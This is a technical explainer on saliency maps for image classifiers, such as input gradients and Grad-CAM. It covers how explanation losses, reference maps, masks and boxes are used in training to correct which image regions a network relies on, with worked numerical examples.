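# Correcting the saliency maps of image classifiers with explanation losses and secondary prediction tasks

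## What a saliency map shows and how it can be biased

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on pictures that people have already labelled. A label such as "fish" doesn't show where the fish is in the picture. If most of the fish in the collection are pictured with an angler behind them, the network can get the label right from the angler, and training will count that answer as correct.

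A saliency map is a heatmap over a picture that scores how much each region mattered to the prediction. Researchers first used such maps to inspect finished networks. Some now also use them in training. They compute the map while the network is learning and add an explanation loss, a term that penalises the map for differing from a reference or for highlighting the wrong region. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) does this for blurred, discoloured and dark photographs, using a network that outputs the map alongside the label. Correcting the map is meant to make the network rely on the right part of the picture, but it may not, because the map is a short summary of a very large calculation, and training can change the summary while leaving much of the calculation as it was.

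### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these grids through a series of layers, each with its own set of filters. A filter is a small grid of adjustable numbers called weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input, so their filters can respond to larger things, such as a fin or a wheel.

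The last layers combine the final feature maps into one number per class, the class score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on saliency maps, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network with five convolutional layers. The first layer had 64 filters, the other four had 256 each, and the network produced 1,000 class scores. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

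The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "fish", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the picture shows a fish, the loss is about 0.41, and it approaches zero as the probability of "fish" approaches 1.

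Training uses gradients to lower the loss. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its rates of change, one for each number it depends on. Back-propagation works backwards through the layers to find how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Back-propagation can also find how much a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. The saliency maps discussed here are made from these pixel gradients.

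### The input gradient and Grad-CAM

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the simplest map with a classifier that has no layers at all. Suppose the score for "fish" is just a weighted sum of the pixels. Then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but for very small changes to one particular picture it behaves almost like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels:

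$$w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I_0$ is the image, and the derivative is called the input gradient. To draw it as a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value at each pixel and kept the largest value across the three colour channels. This requires only one backward pass through the network and no labels showing where the object is.

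The input gradient only describes the effect of small changes. A pixel can matter a lot and still have a gradient near zero, if changing it slightly makes no difference but deleting it along with its neighbours would. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary (the line where the predicted label flips). Input gradient maps also tend to look speckled, which makes them hard to read.

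Grad-CAM gives smoother maps because it works on the feature maps of a late layer and leaves the pixels alone. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the map in two steps. They first give every feature map $A^k$ a single weight, the average over all its cells of the gradient of the class score $y^c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

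$Z$ is the number of cells in the feature map. They then add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set every negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The class score here is the raw score before the softmax. The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise this score, because regions with negative totals are likely to belong to other classes.

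Suppose one feature map responds to fins and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "fish", while another responds to hands and has a weight of −0.2. Over the fish's tail, the activations are 4 for fins and 1 for hands, so the saliency map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Over the angler's hand, the activations are 0 and 5, which gives −1, and the ReLU changes this to 0. The heatmap therefore highlights the fish but not the hand. Now suppose hands had been common in the training pictures of fish and the weight for hands were +0.3. The value would be 2.3 over the tail and 1.5 over the hand, so the heatmap would also highlight the hand, though less brightly.

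Grad-CAM loses a lot of detail. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretches it over the photograph. Averaging the gradients loses more information. If the score rises with a feature map's activity in the left half of the picture and falls equally with its activity in the right half, the average gradient is zero and that feature map contributes nothing to the heatmap, even though the score depends on every cell of it.

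Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM maps match what the network uses by comparing them with occlusion, a slower method that covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The older methods in the comparison scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220. The match is still weak, so training a network on its Grad-CAM map means training it on a rough measure of what it uses.

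### Degraded pictures, shortcuts and social bias

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues use "bias" in the engineering sense of a systematic error. Here the error is image degradation, such as blur from a moving camera or a privacy filter, a colour cast from a wrong white balance, or the darkness of evening. Their opening example is a photograph of a man holding a fish. When the photograph is sharp, an ordinary network's Grad-CAM map for the label "Fish" covers the fish. As they increase the blur, the map for the same label shifts onto the man and the background. Further training on blurred pictures, using only the labels, did not return the map to the fish.

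Zhang and colleagues write that these displaced maps do reflect the reasoning of the uncorrected network, which they say uses the man once the fish is blurred. They object that the map no longer fits what people expect, so somebody checking a correct "Fish" label sees the man highlighted and rejects the label. *AR2*, by a separate group (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), reports similar movement in class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Noise, blur and weather effects shifted the maps of ordinary networks or broke them into fragments, and the displacement was accompanied by a loss of accuracy.

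Shortcuts are a different problem, and they occur even in sharp pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. In a well-known example, the network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) scores small patches of a picture separately, so one can list the patches that count most for each class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, those patches often showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers hold up a tench to be photographed, so fingers predict the label very well.

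Other evidence supports the finding but also shows that a classifier can count fingers towards "tench" without needing them. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) alters pictures just enough to change a classifier's label. When it altered pictures towards "tench", human fingers and even faces appeared in some of them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested a network on tench photographs from the web. The network recognised 40 out of 40 with people holding the fish and 39 out of 40 with the fish in a net, but was less accurate on fish under water. For some other classes, the cue is enough by itself. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) presents photographs of bird feeders without birds that ImageNet classifiers consistently label "hummingbird".

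Both problems may affect the blurred "Fish" photograph. Zhang and colleagues ran their object-recognition experiment on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose fish class is the tench, according to the class list in the software library PyTorch. In the toy calculation above, with a weight of +0.3 for hands, suppose blur cuts the fin activation over the tail from 4 to 1. The value there falls from 2.3 to 0.8 while the value over the hand stays at 1.5, so the peak of the map moves to the angler. In this way, a weak shortcut that hardly shows in the map of a sharp picture could dominate the map of a blurred one. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the Debiased-CAM paper's remark that the ordinary network had learned spurious correlations.

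If a picture is degraded, the map for its clean original can serve as a target. This doesn't work for a shortcut, because the map for the clean picture may already highlight the angler.

A shortcut can also be a social bias, meaning unfair treatment of groups of people, but this third sense of "bias" is not the one meant here. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

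### Plausibility, fidelity and agreement with the clean-image map

A "good" map can mean at least three things. Plausibility is how well the map matches what people mark as relevant. Fidelity is how well it matches what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a strict version, in which a map must mark all and only the regions that substantially influence the output. Agreement with the clean-image map is how closely the map for a degraded image matches the original model's map for the clean image.

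The terms are easy to confuse because Zhang and colleagues call agreement with the clean-image map "CAM Faithfulness", while most other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean fidelity. The map that shifts onto the man has low "CAM Faithfulness" but high fidelity, since by their own account it is true to the network that produced it.

Consider a network that labels the blurred photograph "Fish" because of the man, while its map highlights the fish. Plausibility is high because people would also mark the fish. Agreement with the clean-image map is high too, because the original network's map for the sharp photograph also covers the fish. Fidelity is poor, because the map leaves out the man. An explanation loss raises this concern because it rewards the network for how its map looks. A faithful map would have highlighted the man and alerted someone to the problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable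 NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language software but defines its terms generally, warns that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

Researchers have several ways to put numbers on a map:

- *Correlation between maps.* Pearson's correlation compares two maps cell by cell and gives 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. Doubling the brightness of a whole map doesn't change it. Zhang and colleagues use it for agreement with the clean-image map, partly because it tracks human judgements of similarity better than the average difference between pixels does.
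- *Overlap with a mask.* A mask is an outline of the object, usually drawn by a person. The researcher picks a brightness threshold, keeps the cells above it, and divides the area that the kept cells share with the mask by the area that either one covers. If the map keeps 50 cells, the fish fills 40 and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The result depends on the threshold, so Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, average over 101 of them.
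- *Share of saliency inside a mask.* This is the map's total inside the outline divided by its total over the whole picture, and Dembinsky and colleagues call it Importance Mass. It needs no threshold, but it does need a baseline: if the fish fills 30% of the picture, a completely uniform map already scores 0.30.

All of these measures compare a map with another map or with an outline. They don't involve running the network on a changed picture, so they can't expose the network that uses the man but whose map highlights the fish. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, a faithful map will also score badly against an object's outline when the classifier relies on the object's surroundings.

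Tests of fidelity therefore alter the image. Dembinsky and colleagues replace pixels in order from highest to lowest saliency and check how soon the predicted label changes, then repeat the test in reverse order. If the map is faithful, the label should change early in the first run and late in the second. Filling pixels with a fixed colour produces an image unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the prediction. The result also depends on the size of the patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

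A perfect fidelity score doesn't prove that the network uses the right evidence. If a network relies entirely on a coloured square in the corner, a map that highlights the square is faithful. It is possible to measure what the network relies on without a map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of classifiers for breast X-rays, fills in the lesion to look like the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The equivalent test for the photograph is to paint out the fish, then the man, and see which removal changes the network's label.

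## How a loss on a saliency map is added to training

A training program can only correct a saliency map if it has a number for how wrong the map is. It adds this number to the ordinary classification loss and lowers the sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is usually the cross-entropy, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the explanation loss, and the explanation weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the classification loss. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. The explanation loss is used only during training, so the trained network labels new pictures without masks or reference maps.

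### Three explanation losses

This line of work began with the input gradient. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a mask that marks the parts of each input that should be irrelevant to the label, and penalised the input gradient under the mask. Their full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \mu\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

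The first term is the cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if picture $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$, with its own strength $\mu$. The middle term is the explanation loss. The mask $m_{nd}$ is 1 where input value $x_{nd}$ is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. If the mask covers the angler's hand and the gradient at one value there is 0.02, that value adds 0.0004 to the sum. Values outside the mask add nothing, however large their gradients.

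Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the fish because the gradient of a relevant input should be small when the picture is far from the decision boundary, which is often the case, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They penalized gradients on the masked inputs rather than deleting those inputs, because people draw masks imprecisely. The gradient of the log-probability worked best in their trials, and summing over all classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class.

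Ross points out that if the mask is 1 everywhere and the sum keeps only the correct class, the result is close to a method that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published in 1992. Their method, called double backpropagation, penalises the sensitivity of the training loss to every input in order to improve accuracy on new data.

Zhang and colleagues penalise a Grad-CAM map instead. They take the mean squared error between the map $H$ for a degraded picture and a reference map $R$, which in their case comes from the clean original:

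$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\,(H_{ij}-R_{ij})^2$$

The map is a grid of $h$ by $w$ cells, and training always uses the map for the correct class. Three fixed layers in the network compute this map with Grad-CAM. They compute the gradient of the class score, average it into one weight per feature map, and combine the feature maps using these weights. Standard software can differentiate through these layers like any others, which makes the map trainable. The loss has a target value for every cell, so the network is also trained to reproduce any mistakes in the reference map.

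A box drawn around an object carries less information than a full map. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, train on chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists drew around each abnormality. They rescale the Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, keep the values of at least 0.5, and penalise the share of this strong saliency that falls outside the box:

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

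$G$ is the saliency that Faruqui and Dubey keep, and $B$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The penalty is the fraction of the kept saliency that lies outside the box. If the kept values add up to 10 and those inside the box add up to 4, the penalty is 0.6. A rectangle around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue, so the penalty doesn't require the saliency to fill the box. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, and each gets its own map and boxes. Faruqui and Dubey average the penalties within each abnormality first and then across abnormalities, so that common abnormalities don't dominate.

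### Double backpropagation

Gradient descent needs to know how the explanation loss changes with every weight in the network. The difficulty is that the map already contains a gradient, so the program has to differentiate a derivative. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary back-propagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass to the backward pass that follows it. For a penalty on the input gradient, one training step goes like this:

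1. *Forward pass.* The program runs the picture through the layers to get the class score and stores the values at each layer.
2. *Backward pass.* It works back from the class score to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, from which it calculates the explanation loss.
3. *Back through the backward pass.* Starting from the explanation loss, it retraces step 2 in reverse, which means travelling from the pixels towards the class score. This shows how each weight affected the loss through its use in step 2.
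4. *Back through the forward pass.* Step 2 also relied on values stored in step 1, so the program travels from the class score to the pixels once more to account for them.

Each weight affects the saliency loss through both the forward pass and the backward pass. The program sums the gradients from the two passes, adds the gradient of the classification loss, and updates the weight.

The calculation can be done by hand for a small network that multiplies its one input $x$ by $w_1$, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by $w_2$. With $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the score is 6. The input gradient is $w_1 w_2$, which is also 6, and squaring it gives a penalty of 36. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1w_2^2 = 36$, so lowering $w_1$ by 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.36.

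The penalty can train a ReLU network because training adjusts the weights, and changing $w_1$ changes the input gradient. The penalty is flat only with respect to the picture. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and changing $x$ from 1 to 1.1 leaves the input gradient at 6. Etmann shows that the same holds for ReLU networks in general. As long as no unit switches on or off, the input gradient of the raw class score is constant in the pixels and in the biases (the constants that each layer adds), but it varies linearly with the weights of any one layer.

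When a unit does switch, the gradient jumps. In the small network it drops from 6 to 0 as soon as $x$ becomes negative, and this cannot be predicted from derivatives taken beforehand. Etmann trained a small ReLU network to imitate a sine curve and plotted how the derivative of the penalty changed with a single weight. The plot for one input had a sharp jump, while the average over a batch of 256 inputs had many small jumps close together and was almost smooth. Etmann's explanation for why the jumps do little harm in practice is that real training also averages over batches. This is only a toy demonstration, but it is consistent with the fact that people train ReLU networks this way.

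### Time and memory

Most of the computing time goes into applying each layer's filters, forwards or backwards. Etmann counts $2L-1$ of these operations in an ordinary training step for a network with $L$ layers, and up to $5L-2$ in a step with a penalty on the input gradient. For 50 layers, the penalty raises the count from 99 to up to 248, about two and a half times as many. The count falls to $4L-1$ (199 for 50 layers) if the penalty is on the gradient of the training loss, because the program can then reuse some values. It is also $4L-1$ for a ReLU network with a penalty on the gradient of the raw class score, where step 4 contributes nothing because the stored values affect that gradient only by determining which units are on.

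Memory use also rises because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the backward pass, which ordinary training can discard as it goes.

Grad-CAM should add much less of this overhead than the input gradient. Its gradient only goes back as far as a late layer, so steps 2 and 3 cover just the few layers between that layer and the class score. Still, in an earlier study with one network per disease, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) limited their batches to 12 X-rays, partly because the images were large and partly because Grad-CAM needed extra memory. A network that predicts several abnormalities at once also needs a separate gradient for each map.

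### A worked example

Suppose a network ends in two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to fins and is 1 in the top left cell, where the fish is. The second responds to hands and is 1 in the bottom right cell, where the angler is. All other cells are 0. The class score for "fish" is 2 times the mean of the first map plus 4 times the mean of the second:

$$y = 2\cdot\tfrac14 + 4\cdot\tfrac14 = 1.5$$

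Raising any cell of the fin map by a small amount raises the score by 2/4 of that amount, so the fin map's channel weight is 0.5. The hand map's is 4/4, or 1.0. The Grad-CAM map is therefore 0.5 in the top left and 1.0 in the bottom right, which makes the angler brighter than the fish.

Suppose the reference map is 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. The errors are then −0.5 in the top left, 1.0 in the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125. The derivative of this loss with respect to each cell of the saliency map is twice that cell's error divided by four, which gives −0.25 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right.

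Each cell of the map is a channel weight multiplied by a feature, so the training program can pass this signal back through the weight and through the feature.

The error depends on the score weights, 2 for the fin and 4 for the hand, through the channel weights. Each channel weight is a quarter of its score weight, so the error's derivatives are −0.25/4 = −0.0625 for the fin's score weight and 0.5/4 = 0.125 for the hand's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a step of size 1 raises the fin's score weight to 2.0625 and lowers the hand's to 3.875. The error falls to about 0.293. The route through the channel weights is second-order because those weights are themselves gradients.

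The route through the features treats the channel weights as fixed. The derivative for the active cell of the fin map is 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, and for the active cell of the hand map it is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The program can't set features directly, so it passes these values on to the filters in earlier layers, which learn to respond more strongly to the fin and less strongly to the hand. (Two empty cells also get non-zero derivatives, but if they are empty because a ReLU is off, the signal ends there.)

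A stopped gradient closes the second-order route by telling the software to treat the channel weights as constants:

| Derivative of the explanation loss with respect to | Full gradient | Channel weights held constant |
|---|---|---|
| score weight of the fin map | −0.0625 | 0 |
| score weight of the hand map | 0.125 | 0 |
| top left cell of the fin map | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| bottom right cell of the hand map | 0.5 | 0.5 |

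With the gradient stopped, only the classification loss trains the two score weights. If hands predict "fish" in the training pictures, lowering the hand weight would not reduce that loss.

Stopping both routes would leave the explanation loss with no effect. In some comparison networks, Zhang and colleagues add what they call a non-differentiable map loss to the classification loss but do not use it to update the weights. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, so if these networks improve, the improvement probably comes from the rest of their training, such as training on blurred pictures.

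In this example the cells of the map add up to the class score, 1.5, because after computing the feature maps the network only averages them and takes a weighted sum. In such a network, correcting the map changes how much each cell contributes to the score, but it may not change how much each part of the photograph contributes. A cell in a late layer draws on a large area of the photograph, so the filters could learn to carry information about the angler into the top left cell, where it would appear on the map as evidence from the fish.

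### Grad-CAM on a transformer

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which don't have feature maps of this kind. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It usually adds a class token, which doesn't represent any one patch. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, in each of which an operation called attention mixes information between tokens and further layers then process each token separately. After the last block, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

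To get a Grad-CAM map from a vision transformer, one drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a grid by their position in the image. If each token has 768 numbers, this gives 768 grids, which can serve as feature maps. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify six places in each block from which to take the numbers, including the attention values and the block's output. Each grid can be weighted by the average gradient over the patch tokens or by the gradient at the class token. Across all blocks, these choices give well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard model.

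For a photograph of a terrier that the model labelled correctly, some of these maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the correct map. Maps from the final layer could be nearly blank because the classifier does not use the patch tokens that leave the last block. Changing those tokens has no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero.

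Researchers seldom say which version of Grad-CAM they used. Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their version or cited work that had adapted Grad-CAM to transformers. The choice of version matters more for an explanation loss than for an illustration, because training corrects one map out of a hundred and may leave the others uncorrected.

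In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey use the patch tokens that enter the last block of the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. These tokens can still affect the class token through the attention in that block, so their gradients don't vanish. For Swin-B, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, they use the features of the final stage.

They also handle the gradient differently by network, using the second-order route for EfficientNet-B1, which is convolutional, and holding the channel weights constant for the three transformers. The paper doesn't give a reason, but the worked example suggests one. EfficientNet-B1 normally ends as the example does, with an average and a weighted sum, so each channel weight is a score weight divided by the number of cells, which is trivial to differentiate. In the two ViTs, a whole block lies between the chosen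 tokens and the class score. The channel weights therefore depend on the attention between all the patches, and the second-order route has to differentiate through that block again.

The amount of computation can be large. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 patches. Attention compares every token with every other, which produces about 16.8 million values, and a standard block of this size does this 12 times in parallel. But computation is probably not the only reason, because ViT-B/32 has a quarter as many patches and so about a sixteenth as many comparisons, and the Swin-B features lie close to the class score. Faruqui and Dubey may also have wanted one stable procedure for all three transformers.

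With the gradient stopped, the explanation loss trains fewer weights in these models. In the two ViTs, it can change the tokens that enter the last block, but it does not train that block or the classifier after it. The channel weights also change whenever the tokens do, but the gradient calculation omits this effect, so a training step that should improve the map may not. Stopping the gradient also makes the four networks harder to compare, because EfficientNet-B1 differs from the others in how the loss trains it as well as in its design.

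### Normalising the map

The raw values of a Grad-CAM map depend on the size of the class score, so the network can easily reduce a squared error by shrinking the score. In the worked example, halving both score weights changes the map's values to 0.25 and 0.5. The error drops from 0.3125 to about 0.203, although the angler is still twice as bright as the fish.

Min-max normalisation prevents this. It subtracts the smallest value in the map from every cell and divides by the range:

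$$\bar H_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij}-\min H}{\max H-\min H+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids division by zero. Both versions of the example map now come out as 0.5 and 1.0, so shrinking the score no longer lowers the loss. In their earlier study, Faruqui and Dubey add that normalising keeps images with large raw values from dominating the loss and makes training steadier. But a normalised map no longer shows how much evidence there was, so a faint response looks as bright as a strong one. If the ReLU has set the entire map to zero, normalising leaves it at zero and there is no gradient to learn from.

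As the formula is written, the penalty provides no training signal for a picture if all the saliency that passes the 0.5 cut-off lies outside the box. Suppose the box in the worked example covers the top left cell. The saliency there is 0.5, which just passes, and the penalty is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67. If the saliency were 0.4, the cut-off would remove it. All the remaining saliency would lie outside the box, and the penalty would be exactly 1 and stay there under any small change to the map. The map for such a picture can improve only if training on other pictures raises the saliency inside its box above the cut-off.

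The choice of score to differentiate also affects the scale. In the earlier study, Faruqui and Dubey compared seven options, some based on the raw scores for "disease" and "no disease" and others on the probabilities. The raw scores gave maps that matched the radiologists' boxes better and more consistently, probably because probabilities level off. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The gradients used to make the map therefore almost disappear once the network is confident.

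### Choosing the explanation weight

Engineers usually set a number like $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data, which are labelled pictures held back from training. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail here. If the validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, a network that uses the shortcut will score well on them, and engineers may choose a $\lambda$ too small to stop the network from using it.

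They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the explanation loss is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their tests, accuracy on data without the shortcut was also highest at this point, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They set $\lambda$ to 1,000 in most of their experiments because squared input gradients are tiny. The single masked value with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the explanation loss, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 0.4, close to the cross-entropy of 0.41 for a fish predicted with probability 0.67.

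If $\lambda$ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing. A network whose output doesn't depend on the image has an input gradient of zero everywhere, so its penalty is zero. A smaller but still strong penalty can make the network respond too smoothly to its input.

The right weight depends on the loss. The outside-the-box penalty lies between 0 and 1. Faruqui and Dubey tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with one training run for each weight and network. Most of the improvement in the maps came from raising the weight from 0 to 0.1. Within each run, they kept the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy, and the warning about shared shortcuts applies to this choice too.

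## Where the reference map comes from

An explanation loss also teaches the network the reference map's mistakes, so how the reference is made matters. Some research groups pay people to draw it, some take it from another network, and some generate it during training.

### Masks and boxes drawn by people

A person can trace the outline of the fish or draw a rectangle around it. The rectangle is much quicker to draw, but it includes some water and perhaps the angler's fingers. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four explanation losses that use such boxes. The researchers trained their models on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object at once.

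The losses differ mainly in how they treat the inside of the box. Suppose a saliency map has 16 cells, the box covers 6 of them, and the fish fills 3 of those 6. A map that is 1 on the fish and 0 elsewhere is about as good as a map can be. But a loss that averages the difference between the map and the box is still 3/16, and the network can only reduce it to zero by also highlighting the three cells of water in the box. A loss that penalises only the saliency outside the box is already zero. This is why many explanation losses don't constrain the saliency inside the region.

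A blank map also satisfies a loss that only suppresses saliency outside the box. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, criticise such losses for ignoring how much saliency is inside the region. Their own loss is the mean saliency outside the region minus the mean inside. In the example this gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and filling the box would lower it to −1, so this loss also rewards highlighting water. The problem is smaller for Hundal and colleagues because they use exact outlines, but an outline only shows where the object is. One of their datasets consists of cat and dog breeds. If the classifier recognises a dog's breed by its ears, an accurate map would highlight the ears, but the loss rewards highlighting the whole dog evenly.

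Rao and colleagues propose a loss that avoids both problems. Much like Faruqui and Dubey's penalty, it rewards the share of the saliency inside the box, but it counts all positive saliency, not just the strongest. The fish-only map already has a share of 1, so filling the box can't raise it, and fading the whole map leaves the share unchanged.

In the comparison, the share loss gave the best shares for a given classification accuracy, and the average-difference loss gave the best overlap with the boxes. This is unsurprising, since each loss optimizes something close to the measure on which it did best. A more informative check used the exact outlines that exist for some of the PASCAL VOC test pictures. It showed that, within the boxes, networks trained with the share loss put more of their saliency on the object itself.

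Reference boxes can also be too small for the saliency map's grid. Faruqui and Dubey project the radiologists' boxes onto the grid of the Grad-CAM map, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in ViT-B/32. A box around a small lesion can be far smaller than one cell, and the map cannot mark a region that small. Training helped least in such cases, including examples of pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening. The measurement is also unreliable, because the share of saliency inside a tiny box can be close to zero even when the map highlights the right structure.

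Radiologists also disagree. Faruqui and Dubey pool all the radiologists' boxes and count a cell as inside the permitted region if any box for that abnormality covers it, so disagreement enlarges the region and weakens the penalty.

### How many annotations, and how accurate

A few boxes can change the maps substantially. When Rao and colleagues used boxes for only 25 PASCAL VOC training pictures, 1% of the total, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. With boxes for 10% of the pictures, the maps were about as good as with boxes for all of them. These results are for B-cos networks, which give each pixel's exact contribution to the class score. Grad-CAM maps may need more boxes.

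Rao and colleagues tested whether so few boxes also change what a network relies on. They used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which all training pictures show landbirds against land and waterbirds against water, again with boxes for 1% of the pictures. Accuracy on waterbirds shown against land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the share loss and to 51.1% with the average-difference loss. The boxes reduced the reliance on the background, but 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

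They also tested inaccurate boxes by enlarging them by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results stayed nearly the same with the share loss but became markedly worse with the average-difference loss. As the example above explains, the share loss only allows saliency in the added cells, while the average-difference loss pushes the network to fill them. Because an enlarged box still contains the whole object, the test doesn't show how much harm a box in the wrong place would do.

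### Maps from another network

In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2017, Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis extended this to maps and called it attention transfer. They compute each map by summing the squared values of all the feature maps at each cell. The calculation uses no gradient or class, so the map shows where a layer is active whether or not that activity affects the score.

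Other early work used class-specific maps. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduced a variant of Grad-CAM and trained a 16-layer student on the maps of a 40-layer teacher. The student's error rate was 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ maps and 6.86% with ordinary Grad-CAM maps. When the student also learned from the teacher's outputs, these rates fell to 5.56% and 5.8%. The teacher's error rate was 5.8%.

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a map term to the usual distillation loss:

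$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(H^{\text{teacher}}, H^{\text{student}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two maps are proportional. Both maps are for the class the teacher predicts. With 50 ImageNet pictures per class, matching Grad-CAM maps raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full dataset, accuracy was 71.8% with or without matching.

This kind of reference requires no human labour, but the teacher normally has to process every picture again each time the program crops or flips it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried computing each map once and then cropping and flipping it along with the picture. In an experiment with B-cos networks, the gain from maps was 5.3 points with this shortcut and 8.1 without it.

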